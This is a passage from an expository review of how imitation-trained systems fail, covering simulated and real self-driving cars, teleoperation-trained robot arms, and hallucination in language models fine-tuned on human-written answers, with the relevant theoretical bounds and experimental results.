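The rule-based program lost only 1.8% of its success rate on the changed routes. However, Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new situations before testing it, so this result is not a fair measure of how well a demonstrator copes with surprises.

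### One demonstrator and two imitators

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, compared this program with learned policies, two of which were trained on its driving. They varied one measurement at a time, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars. At each width, they recorded how often a policy tried to drive through and how often it got through without contact. They call these two curves a *failure-boundary profile*.

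They also compute *decision accuracy*, the average of how often a system passes cleanly when there is room and how often it stops when there is not. The rule-based program scored 0.74 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.81), and the best learned policy, TFv6, scored 0.60 (0.53 to 0.68). The intervals overlap slightly. A car that never moved would score 0.5, so neither result is impressive.

Much of this does not show up in CARLA's usual driving score, because the score rewards progress along the route even when the car scrapes past an obstacle. Two learned policies, BridgeDrive and HiP-AD, had nearly the same average driving score (71.8 and 70.4). When the gap between the parked cars was too narrow, HiP-AD stopped in 11 of 12 runs, while BridgeDrive never stopped and hit a parked car in all 12.

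TFv6 and BridgeDrive both learned from the rule-based program, so their failures can be set beside those of their demonstrator.

| Behavior | Rule-based demonstrator | TFv6 | BridgeDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when the gap between parked cars is too narrow | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Waits when the gap in oncoming traffic is too short | 13 of 29 | 6 of 29 | 3 of 29 |
| Hits a vending machine that juts into the lane | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
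| Refuses to pass a vending machine and bins on an open road | 0 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The collisions with the vending machine look inherited, since the demonstrator and both imitators hit it every time despite having room to pass. The other failures are new or much more common in the imitators, and the two imitators do not share them. BridgeDrive drives into a gap where the demonstrator always stops, while TFv6 does not pass clutter that the demonstrator always passes, even in some cases where nothing intrudes into the lane. Both learned from the same demonstrator, yet one is too bold and the other too timid, which suggests that the network and the training method determine much of a model's pattern of rare failures.

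These counts come from three runs per setting, and CARLA runs are not repeatable. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same settings and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. So some of the variation between runs comes from the simulator's physics rather than the policy.

### Tesla on public roads

Tesla trains its Full Self-Driving software largely on recordings of people driving, so the software's record on the road is more relevant to the question than any result from the CARLA simulator. Outsiders do not know exactly how much other training or hand-written code the company adds. In most of its cars, a person must watch the road and take over when necessary.

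In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating about 2.88 million Teslas with this software. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites 58 incidents under review, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. The alleged violations included running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and collided with another vehicle.

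Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further fatal crashes in federal records that list Tesla's Full Self-Driving or its older driver-assistance system, Autopilot, as switched on. Redactions in those records limit what the public can learn about the causes. A system that was switched on may also not have been in control. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that federal investigators found the driver in one fatal crash had overridden the software.

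TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that stopped completely on a freeway before the impact. Their stops resemble the unexplained stops of the simulated drivers in the previous section, which can happen when recordings leave out what the driver was braking for. But the resemblance is weak evidence of a common cause, because the report doesn't show that Autopilot learned to stop from human driving.

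Other alleged faults resemble human ones. In October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three videos from social media, and the agency lists no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the complaint has merit. If the cars do speed, they may be copying the human drivers they learned from, since a perfect imitator would speed in school zones as often as people do.

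None of these reports gives a failure rate, because they count incidents and not the miles driven without one. Even with the mileage, a comparison with human drivers would have to deal with several difficulties:

- **Supervision.** If the software by itself would crash every 10,000 miles and the person in the driver's seat prevented 99% of those crashes, the car would crash once per million miles. That is better than any of the human rates given earlier, although the software alone would be worse than all of them.
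- **Roads and conditions.** Drivers choose when to switch the software on. If they use it mostly on freeways in good weather, where crashes per mile are less common anyway, it will look safer than it is.
- **Reporting.** Only 15 of the 82 crashes in the 100-car study reached the police. A company that counts every contact its cars detect will look bad beside police statistics, while one that counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag will look good.

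The supervision problem may soon become smaller. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that on September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers can't take over from the software. NHTSA estimates the number of vehicles at about 1,000. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 3 million miles in a month, enough to show a rate of at most one crash per million miles if there were no crashes.

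### Waymo: fewer crashes, unfamiliar failures

Waymo's driverless cars have a long enough record to measure how often they crash, but that record is not a test of pure imitation. When Waymo (2018) presented ChauffeurNet, it concluded that simply imitating a large number of expert demonstrations was not enough for a reliable system. Lu and colleagues, who worked largely at Waymo, later added reinforcement learning.

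Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This figure is an average over the roads where the cars drove, so if most of those miles were on city streets, it is weak evidence about freeways.

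In November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several of them drove into a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, which a sober driver would hardly ever do. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that there were no collisions, so these incidents would not count against the 82% figure.

More than one car made the same mistake, as one would expect of cars that run largely the same software. The company responded by pausing driverless freeway rides nationwide.

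## Robots trained on human demonstrations

Robots that handle objects are often trained more purely by imitation than driverless cars, which also get a lot of other training. Many of these robots learn a task from a few dozen recordings of a person doing it. People usually make the recordings by *teleoperation*, steering the robot remotely with, for instance, a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. A computer stores the robot's camera images, its joint positions and the person's command many times a second. Behavior cloning then trains a policy to predict the command from the images and joint positions. Some researchers instead record demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, or by having people do the task with a handheld gripper.

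When the robot works alone, the policy commands it instead of the person. At ten decisions per second, a 50-second task takes 500 decisions, and each one starts from wherever the earlier ones left the robot.

### How one mistake can spoil an episode

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much a policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability *e* per step in the situations the demonstrator encounters. If mistakes had no lasting effect, an episode of *T* steps would contain *eT* bad steps on average. But a mistake can take the robot into a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, and in the worst case every remaining step is then bad too.

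*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuition for why the expected loss can grow with the square of an episode's length. If a model has probability *e* of making a mistake at each step, its first mistake comes at step *t* with probability *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t* − 1). In an episode of *T* steps, that mistake spoils the *T* − *t* + 1 steps from there to the end. Summed over all *t*, the expected loss is about *eT*²/2 as long as *eT* is small. With one mistake per 10,000 steps, an episode of 500 steps loses about 12 steps on average, and an episode of 1,000 steps loses about 48. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the average losses would be 0.05 and 0.1 steps.

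People also make mistakes, but they usually recover during the task. The calculation therefore depends heavily on what happens after a mistake.

### Slips and recoveries

Suppose a person operating a robot makes a slip, such as closing the gripper slightly too early, on 0.1% of steps. Over 500 steps, about 39% of episodes contain at least one slip. If no slip is corrected, all of those episodes fail. If the operator corrects 95% of slips, only 2.5% of all episodes fail.

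| Share of slips corrected | Episodes that fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

An imitator that slips exactly as often as this operator but corrects only half of its slips would fail about nine times as often.

Comparing the policy with the operator step by step would hardly reveal the difference. Sixty recorded episodes of this length contain 30,000 steps and about 30 slips. If each correction takes ten steps, corrections make up 1% of the data, so a policy that got every one of those steps wrong would lose only one percentage point of accuracy. The recordings also show recoveries only from the operator's own slips, and the policy may slip in other ways. Gao and colleagues use the example of a gripper that closes without securing the cup. A person would usually notice and try again, but a policy that has seen only successful grasps may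 move on to the sink without the cup.

### Labeling the learner's own situations

A direct remedy is to find out what the demonstrator would do in the situations the policy gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
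2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator label each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Add these examples to the training data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

Over several rounds, the training data comes to include the situations that the policy itself creates. Ross and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the procedure finds a policy that performs well in those situations. If a policy makes *e* mistakes per step on average and learns to recover from any mistake within *k* steps, it loses about *keT* steps in an episode of *T* steps. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, a ten-step recovery and a 500-step episode, it loses about 5 steps, compared with about 107 if it never recovers from its first mistake.

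DAgger can't help when nobody could recover from the mistake, such as when the robot has dropped a glass. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, methods that query the demonstrator do no better than behavior cloning. Labeling is also awkward for people, because they have to supply the right commands while watching the robot rather than controlling it. An easier way to get similar data is to let a person take over when the robot is in trouble and record the correction.

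### Small errors in continuous commands

So far, a mistake has meant choosing the wrong action. But a robot's commands are numbers, such as a joint angle of 0.7312 radians, and a policy almost never outputs exactly the number the person would have chosen. It is slightly wrong at nearly every step, so its success depends on whether these errors fade or grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in a *stable* system. In such a system, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system runs uncontrolled and when the demonstrator controls it. The demonstrator is deterministic and smooth, so similar situations lead to similar commands.

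The proof uses two possible worlds that produce identical demonstrations. In both, the demonstrator stays on the center line after reaching it, so the recordings don't show how the demonstrator would correct a small sideways error. The correct response to that error differs between the two worlds. Let *a* be the strength and direction of the policy's response. With one choice of constants, the error is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + *a* in world A and by −0.9 + *a* in world B.

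The demonstrator uses *a* = −1.4 in world A and *a* = 0.9 in world B, which removes the error in one step. To keep the error from growing, *a* must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in world A, and between −0.1 and 1.9 in world B. No value does both. The best compromise is −0.25, with which the error grows by 15% per step in either world, or about a thousandfold in 50 steps. (World A would be stable if left alone, because its other coordinate damps the sideways one. But the demonstrated behavior cancels that damping, and an accurate imitator copies this.)

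The initial sideways error comes from another part of the task, where the demonstrator's commands follow a curve that a policy can learn only approximately. More demonstrations reduce this error, but halving it delays the growth by only five steps.

Under the general theorem, for some tasks, the loss when the policy runs for *T* steps is at least on the order of 1.05^*T* times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's data, up to a ceiling. For 200 steps, that factor is about 17,000. The result covers every training method that uses only the recordings, provided the resulting policy is smooth, has no memory, and is either deterministic or adds the same kind of noise everywhere. If the system may be unstable when nobody controls it, an exponential bound holds for every kind of policy, and the factor can be as large as 2^*T*.

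These worst-case results prove that such tasks exist, but not that picking up a cup is one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a task built to match their proof and found that, as training continued, ordinary behavior cloning performed the task worse even though its error on held-out recordings kept falling. Random commands did better than every learned policy on this task because a stable system never strays very far under random pushes.

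### How this fits with the horizon-free bound

This result and the theorem of Foster and colleagues, described in the section on average matches, are both correct, even though Foster's error bound does not grow with the length of the episode. The bounds differ because the theorems rest on different assumptions about what training achieves.

Foster and colleagues measure the distance between the probabilities that the policy and the demonstrator give to whole episodes. If one deterministic policy outputs 0.500 and another 0.501, this distance is at its maximum because they never choose the same action, even though the robot would move almost identically. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which a model can learn a whole smooth curve from *n* points to an accuracy of about 1/*n*, but may have no chance of matching a new point exactly. The horizon-free bound remains true for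 such a demonstrator but gives no useful limit. Rounding every command to a grid makes exact matches possible, although the rounding errors can then grow in the same way.

Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues calculate how small it becomes after training on a given number of episodes. Longer episodes contain more examples, so if the same skill applies throughout the task, the error rate per step falls as episodes get longer. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode therefore need not rise.

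That argument assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when it can't, any training objective similar to next-token prediction can amplify the unavoidable error at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

| Result | What training achieves | Policy class contains the demonstrator | Effect of episode length *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | The same action, except with probability *e* per step | Not required | Loss of up to about *eT*² |
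| Foster and colleagues | Nearly the same probabilities for whole episodes | Yes | None |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | The best fit that next-token training can find | No | Error amplified at least in proportion to *T* |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Commands that are close on average | Yes | Error amplified by 1.05^*T* or more in some tasks |

Human demonstrators may be easier to copy than the demonstrator in the exponential result, because their hands are not perfectly steady. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path and the demonstrator reliably corrects deviations. A slightly shaky operator might therefore provide better training data than a precise program. Nobody seems to have measured whether ordinary teleoperation recordings are spread out enough for the theorem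 to apply.

### Similar loss, very different behavior

Even with plenty of data, how well a policy works can depend on when training stops. Each training update uses a small random batch of examples, so it changes the network's weights partly at random. Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, studied the effect of this randomness on simulated walking robots. To make imitation as easy as they could, they used a deterministic neural network as the demonstrator, an imitator large enough to represent it, and 1,000 training episodes of 1,000 steps each.

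In experiments by Block and colleagues, the training loss fell smoothly, but the reward the policy earned when walking on its own swung widely, sometimes from one update to the next. When they changed the weights of a good policy by tiny amounts, some of the resulting policies walked well and others badly, though their losses were almost the same. The swings continued even when every update used newly generated demonstrations, so a shortage of data did not cause them.

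Two policies from the same training run can thus match the demonstrator almost equally well on the recordings and still fail at very different rates, so a developer who picks one by its loss is choosing almost at random. The experiment does not show how often this happens with human demonstrators, because it used a trained program as the demonstrator and measured average reward instead of rare failures.

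Averaging the weights over many updates was the most effective remedy that required little extra computation. After each update, the software moves a second copy of the network a small fraction of the way toward the current weights, and the developer uses that copy. The random movements of the weights largely cancel out in the average. Using much larger batches and making the updates smaller early in training also helped, but both slowed training.

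### Acting in chunks and disturbing the demonstrator

Averaging the weights doesn't fill the gaps in the recordings. Two other common practices address the growth of errors more directly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves when each one works.

*Action chunking* means predicting a sequence of commands and carrying out several of them before using a new observation. A policy that uses a new observation at every step can react to each small error, but the recordings hardly cover the situations where it does so, and its reactions can make the error larger. During a chunk, the policy can't respond to its own errors, so in a stable system they fade. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a simple controller pulls the arm toward whatever position the policy commands.

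A drawback of chunking is that the robot can't respond to anything that happens during a chunk. The robots in the Toyota study described below carry out eight commands at ten per second, so they act for 0.8 seconds at a time without new information. If an object starts to slip at the beginning of a chunk, the robot can't correct for it until the chunk ends.

Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the demonstrations when the system is not stable by itself. Software slightly disturbs the demonstrator's commands during recording, so the demonstrations include corrections. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose for driving. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of random noise is enough, without DAgger's repeated rounds of labeling. Noise was also more reliable on a simulated humanoid than DAgger, which can work poorly when the policy is so bad that the situations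 it reaches are of little use.

The proof concerns small deviations from the demonstrator's path. A demonstrator whose commands are off by a few millimeters will show the robot how to steer back, but may never show it how to pick up a cup that has fallen over. A robot trained this way could accumulate few errors and still be unable to recover from a large one.

### The operator's success rate on the same robot

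Measuring whether imitation-trained policies fail more often than people requires testing both on the same robot and the same task, but few researchers do this. Most papers compare one policy with another and use human demonstrators only as a source of successful recordings.

The humanoid robot system in *Teleopit* (2026) would suit a comparison between a human operator and a policy trained to imitate one. A policy that replaces the operator sends commands through the same interface, and everything downstream of it stays the same. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, keeps the robot balanced in both cases, so neither the person nor the policy has to learn how to avoid falling.

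The number of trials matters too. Suppose an operator failed in 5 of 100 trials and a policy in 1 of 20. Both rates are 5%, but one failure in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 25%, so the policy could be much more reliable than the operator or fail five times as often. Researchers would need about 430 trials each for the operator and the policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the failure rate from 5% to 10%.

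Usually only the trained policy's success rate is available. *TouchBridge* (2026) trained GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot model, on 60 teleoperated demonstrations of each of four tasks, and the model succeeded 77.5% of the time on average. There is no success rate for the human operators to compare with this.

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) reports that, in a condition labeled "Human", three experienced operators succeeded in 397 of 400 trials across ten two-handed tasks. The paper lists this condition beside two methods of remote control, so the operators may have used their bare hands. If so, the result shows that the tasks are easy for people, but not how reliably people do them through a robot.

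People can be much clumsier when controlling a robot remotely than when working by hand. In *SLIM* (2025), operators remotely controlled a four-legged robot fitted with an arm and often ran out of time, sometimes after a cube had slipped from an incomplete grasp. They misjudged distances because they saw the scene through a single camera, and some grew tired despite regular breaks. A policy trained by reinforcement learning was faster and more accurate than the operators. An imitation-trained policy should be compared with people operating the robot, because that is the behavior it copies. A policy that matches their performance may still be far less reliable than a person working by hand.

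### Small changes that defeat a policy

Imitation-trained robots do much worse when conditions differ slightly from the demonstrations. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, trained policies on 45 demonstrations for each of two tasks: picking a particular candy out of a cluttered scene, and moving an object into a bowl. They then shifted objects by up to 5 centimeters, rotated them by up to 30 degrees, and started the robot from unusual positions. In 50 trials per task on the real robot and 200 in simulation, the policies succeeded about 20% to 25% of the time. They grasped the wrong candy, approached at the wrong angle, blocked the camera's view of the object, or got lost after picking it up.

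Ahmed and Begum do not report how people perform under the same changes, but moving a candy by 5 centimeters would hardly affect a person's performance. But the low success rate depends on the mix of changes. The failure rate was only about 40% in about 500 other simulated runs with shifted objects and added noise.

They also built a monitor that estimates whether a run is heading for failure. The estimate depends on whether the camera can see the object, whether the view resembles the demonstrations, and how well the gripper is placed for a grasp. When the estimate falls below zero, the monitor adjusts the command. With the monitor, the policies succeeded in every trial on both tasks, although 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

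On the real robot, the monitor stepped in less than once per run on average. A single timely correction was apparently enough to save most runs that would otherwise have failed, as one would expect if the policies' main weakness was recovery. The monitor learned when to intervene from simulated runs that included many failures, and it could not have learned this from recordings of successful demonstrations.

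In another test, researchers trained five policies from different random starting points and set an alarm to go off when the policies' commands disagreed. The alarm detected unsafe situations barely better than chance (0.525, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), because the policies tended to make the same wrong move. These failures were therefore fairly repeatable, and a vote among the policies would not have prevented them. However, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *Predictive Red Teaming* that weaknesses to lighting, distracting objects and object positions can depend unpredictably on the details of training. Both findings may be true, since some weaknesses can come from the demonstrations and others from the training run.

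Sometimes a policy fails after a change that a person can't see. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a policy trained on 120 demonstrations inserted a pipe 93.3% of the time on the robot used to record them. On a second robot of the same model, it succeeded in one of ten trials and usually got the pipe only partly aligned. People recorded 50 demonstrations on the second robot in about 15 minutes, so they evidently had little trouble switching.

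### Toyota's controlled trials

The most careful evaluation is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025). It compared policies trained on a single task with policies trained first on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, covering more than 500 tasks, and then on individual tasks. In the 1,800 real trials, the testers did not know which policy they were testing, and each policy faced the same starting conditions in random order.

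Broad training helped most when conditions differed from those in training. In simulation, the broadly trained policies were clearly better than the single-task ones on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. Training on many tasks therefore made the policies less brittle, even though they learned only by imitation.

The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for a success rate of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect. The success rates therefore cannot be used to estimate how often imitators fail in general. The researchers also give no success rate for the human operators.

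One failure looks very unlike a person's. A broadly trained policy succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down. In 89 runs, two-thirds of its failures, the robot never left its starting position before time ran out. This behavior disappeared when the researchers changed the conditions to make the task harder. A policy trained only on this task did much better under normal conditions, so the robot and the task don't explain the failures. The behavior resembles the inertia problem in driving, where a stationary car tends to stay stationary, but the researchers don't identify a cause.

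Each result describes one trained network, and the researchers note that their statistics leave out the randomness of training, which was large in the experiments of Block and colleagues. Judging success is also imprecise. When other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, they disagreed with the recorded result in 2.3% of cases. With errors of that size, even very many trials could not reliably distinguish a policy that fails once in a thousand attempts from one that fails once in a hundred.

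### Learning from the robot's own experience

If demonstrations contain too few recoveries, a robot can collect the missing experience itself. *π*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a method in which a pretrained model attempts the task while people step in with corrections, as in the easier version of DAgger. The robot also learns from the outcomes of its own attempts through reinforcement learning. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The company's robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso.

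Halving the failure rate is useful for a robot that folds laundry, where a failure usually only wastes time. Tasks where failures are dangerous need much larger reductions. A robot that fails in 10% of attempts would need its failure rate halved about 17 times to fail only once in a million attempts, and most of the trials described here are too small to measure more than the first few halvings.

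## Language models fine-tuned on written examples

A language model can make false statements even if the writers it learned from made only true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

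Researchers call plausible false statements like these *hallucinations*. Unlike most failures of imitators, hallucinations have a theoretical minimum rate, which holds even if the demonstrators never make a mistake.

### A lower bound on invented facts

The limit comes from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as birthdays or what someone had for lunch. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Two quantities matter most:

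- The *singleton rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of factual statements in the data.
- *Miscalibration* is the distance between the model's probabilities and real frequencies. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a probability of one in a million each make up, on average, one in a million statements in real text.

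Apart from some corrections, the model invents facts at a rate no lower than the singleton rate minus its miscalibration.

Suppose a model learns from 100 million questions about birthdays, each with the correct answer. If 20 million of them are about people who come up only once, the singleton rate is 20%.

1. The singleton rate is also a good estimate of how often a new question will concern someone who is not in the data at all, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. Here that is about 20% of new questions.
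2. The model can't know these people's birthdays. Its best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365, ignoring leap years.
3. A date drawn at these probabilities is wrong 364 times out of 365. The model therefore gives a false birthday in reply to about 19.95% of all questions, even if it remembers every birthday it has seen.

The model could output "I don't know" instead, but that would raise its training loss. If the writers always gave a date, guessing evenly among the dates gives a loss of 5.9 nats per unknown birthday, while putting 99% of the probability on "I don't know" and spreading the rest over the dates gives 10.5. Log loss barely penalizes the rare crashes discussed earlier, but here the policy with the lowest loss fails a fifth of the time.

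Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to cover questions and training data in which some answers are "I don't know". With 99% confidence, the rate of false answers is at least

r − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d,

where r is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and d is the miscalibration. They measure d at a single threshold, by comparing how often the model and the training data produce answers that the model rates above 1/W. They also show that d equals the rate at which the training loss would change if one scaled all those probabilities up or down together. At a minimum of the loss this rate is zero, so ordinary training should leave d small.

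For birthdays, W is 364. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration.

| Training examples | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed rate of false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The formula guarantees nothing with fewer than about 330,000 examples. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that, with 100 million examples, would give false answers at most 20.1% of the time.

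The original version is much weaker for birthdays. At 99% confidence, one of its corrections is 300 divided by the number of false statements for each true one. For birthdays, this correction is 82 percentage points, which leaves no bound. It is useful only for facts with far more false variants, such as who ate which sandwich, where and why.

### Objections to the bound

The title of the first paper overstates what it proves, as its authors partly acknowledge. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents a fact. Kalai and colleagues use this example to show that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated models. The bound therefore applies mainly to models immediately after their initial training on large amounts of text.

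It also exempts facts that follow a rule. A model can learn to add numbers it has never seen, so there is no statistical reason for it to get sums wrong. Facts that appear many times are exempt too, which excludes one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Models often invent references to articles and books, although most publications appear on several web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store them all. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

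The original proof also assumes that all the facts missing from the training data are equally likely on average. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training data, so the bound eventually rules nothing out. In practice, some missing facts are more likely than others. For example, a model that knows someone eats the same lunch every day can guess what they will eat tomorrow.

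Later training can reduce hallucinations by making the model less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this stage because developers optimize their models for tests that reward guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

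In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each word from the previous one. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share that appeared only once (the singleton rate). As this rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were invented rose from about 0% to about 50%. The singleton rate alone might suggest a rise twice as steep, but miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound. In further experiments, including some with fine-tuned language models, they repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make the model overconfident about them. This reduced hallucinations by up to 40%, which supports the idea that calibration and truthfulness can conflict.

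### When the writer knows more than the model

Fine-tuning on written answers adds another cause of invented facts. The people who write the answers know facts that the model has not learned, and they state those facts with justified confidence. A model that copies them learns to write just as confidently without the knowledge.

Leo Gao described the problem in an essay from 2021, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Let h be something the writer knows and the model doesn't, such as a date the writer has just looked up. The best imitation gives each text x the probability

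P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h),

summed over all possible values of h. Sampling from this formula is equivalent to guessing a value of h and then writing as if one had observed it. The chess model without a clock also averaged over something it couldn't observe, but it only made mistakes at the wrong times. A language model states its guess as a fact.

Gao's argument also covers questions the model should ask. If a person needs to check a fact in 1% of conversations and the model needs to in 20%, a model that copies the person faithfully will still check in only 1%. Conversely, a model that knows more than the writer would ask needless questions or imitate the writer's ignorance. Gao considers this less dangerous because it mostly wastes effort and hides what the model can do.

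John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. The technology news site The Decoder reports his example. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model learned the title in its first training, the example trains it to give information it has. If it didn't, the example trains it to produce a film title without that information. The person writing the example cannot tell which will happen. Examples that answer "I don't know" have the opposite problem, because they train the model to withhold an answer it may have.

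Schulman proposed fixing this with reinforcement learning that rewards the model based on whether its own answers are right. Goldberg (2023) restated the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and applied it to models trained to copy a stronger model's answers. Goldberg argued that these models learn to make things up because the stronger model knows more than they do. One reader replied that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, models trained only on demonstrations had hallucinated less than those trained with reinforcement learning. Another answered that this was true only of the largest model. At the time, there was little direct evidence for the argument.

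### Testing the mismatch

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out what it already knew, they asked it each question, such as where a town is or who founded a company, with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected the most probable answer and 16 sampled answers. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, as happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

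The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had memorized everything, they had done a lot. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

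where accuracy is in percent, and K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the whole dataset. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them costs about 4 percentage points.

The loss was larger than average on questions about the facts the model had known best, which it had answered correctly with all ten prompts. After training on unknown examples only, its accuracy on these questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. So the fine-tuned model gave false answers to many questions it had previously answered correctly, although every training example was true. Few developers would train for 50 passes, however, so a loss this large is possible but not usual.

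In the dataset with equal shares of known and unknown facts, replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know" reduced false answers from 57% of all test questions to about 22% at the best stopping point. Correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, because the model declined some questions it could have answered.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied which false answers a model gives. They proposed that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions with a blind guess that reflects the answers to the unfamiliar questions in its training data. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. In one dataset, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new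 questions, the less familiar the topic was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on trivia questions with written answers. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to questions unfamiliar to it gave that answer more often when new questions were less familiar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and it abstained equally often whether or not a question was familiar. To teach a model when to abstain, the training data therefore had to express doubt where the model itself lacked knowledge, and a human writer can't see where that is.

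Kang and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning alone does not stop a model from guessing. They gave the model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. Without that penalty, abstaining is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 60%.

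### Habit or interference?

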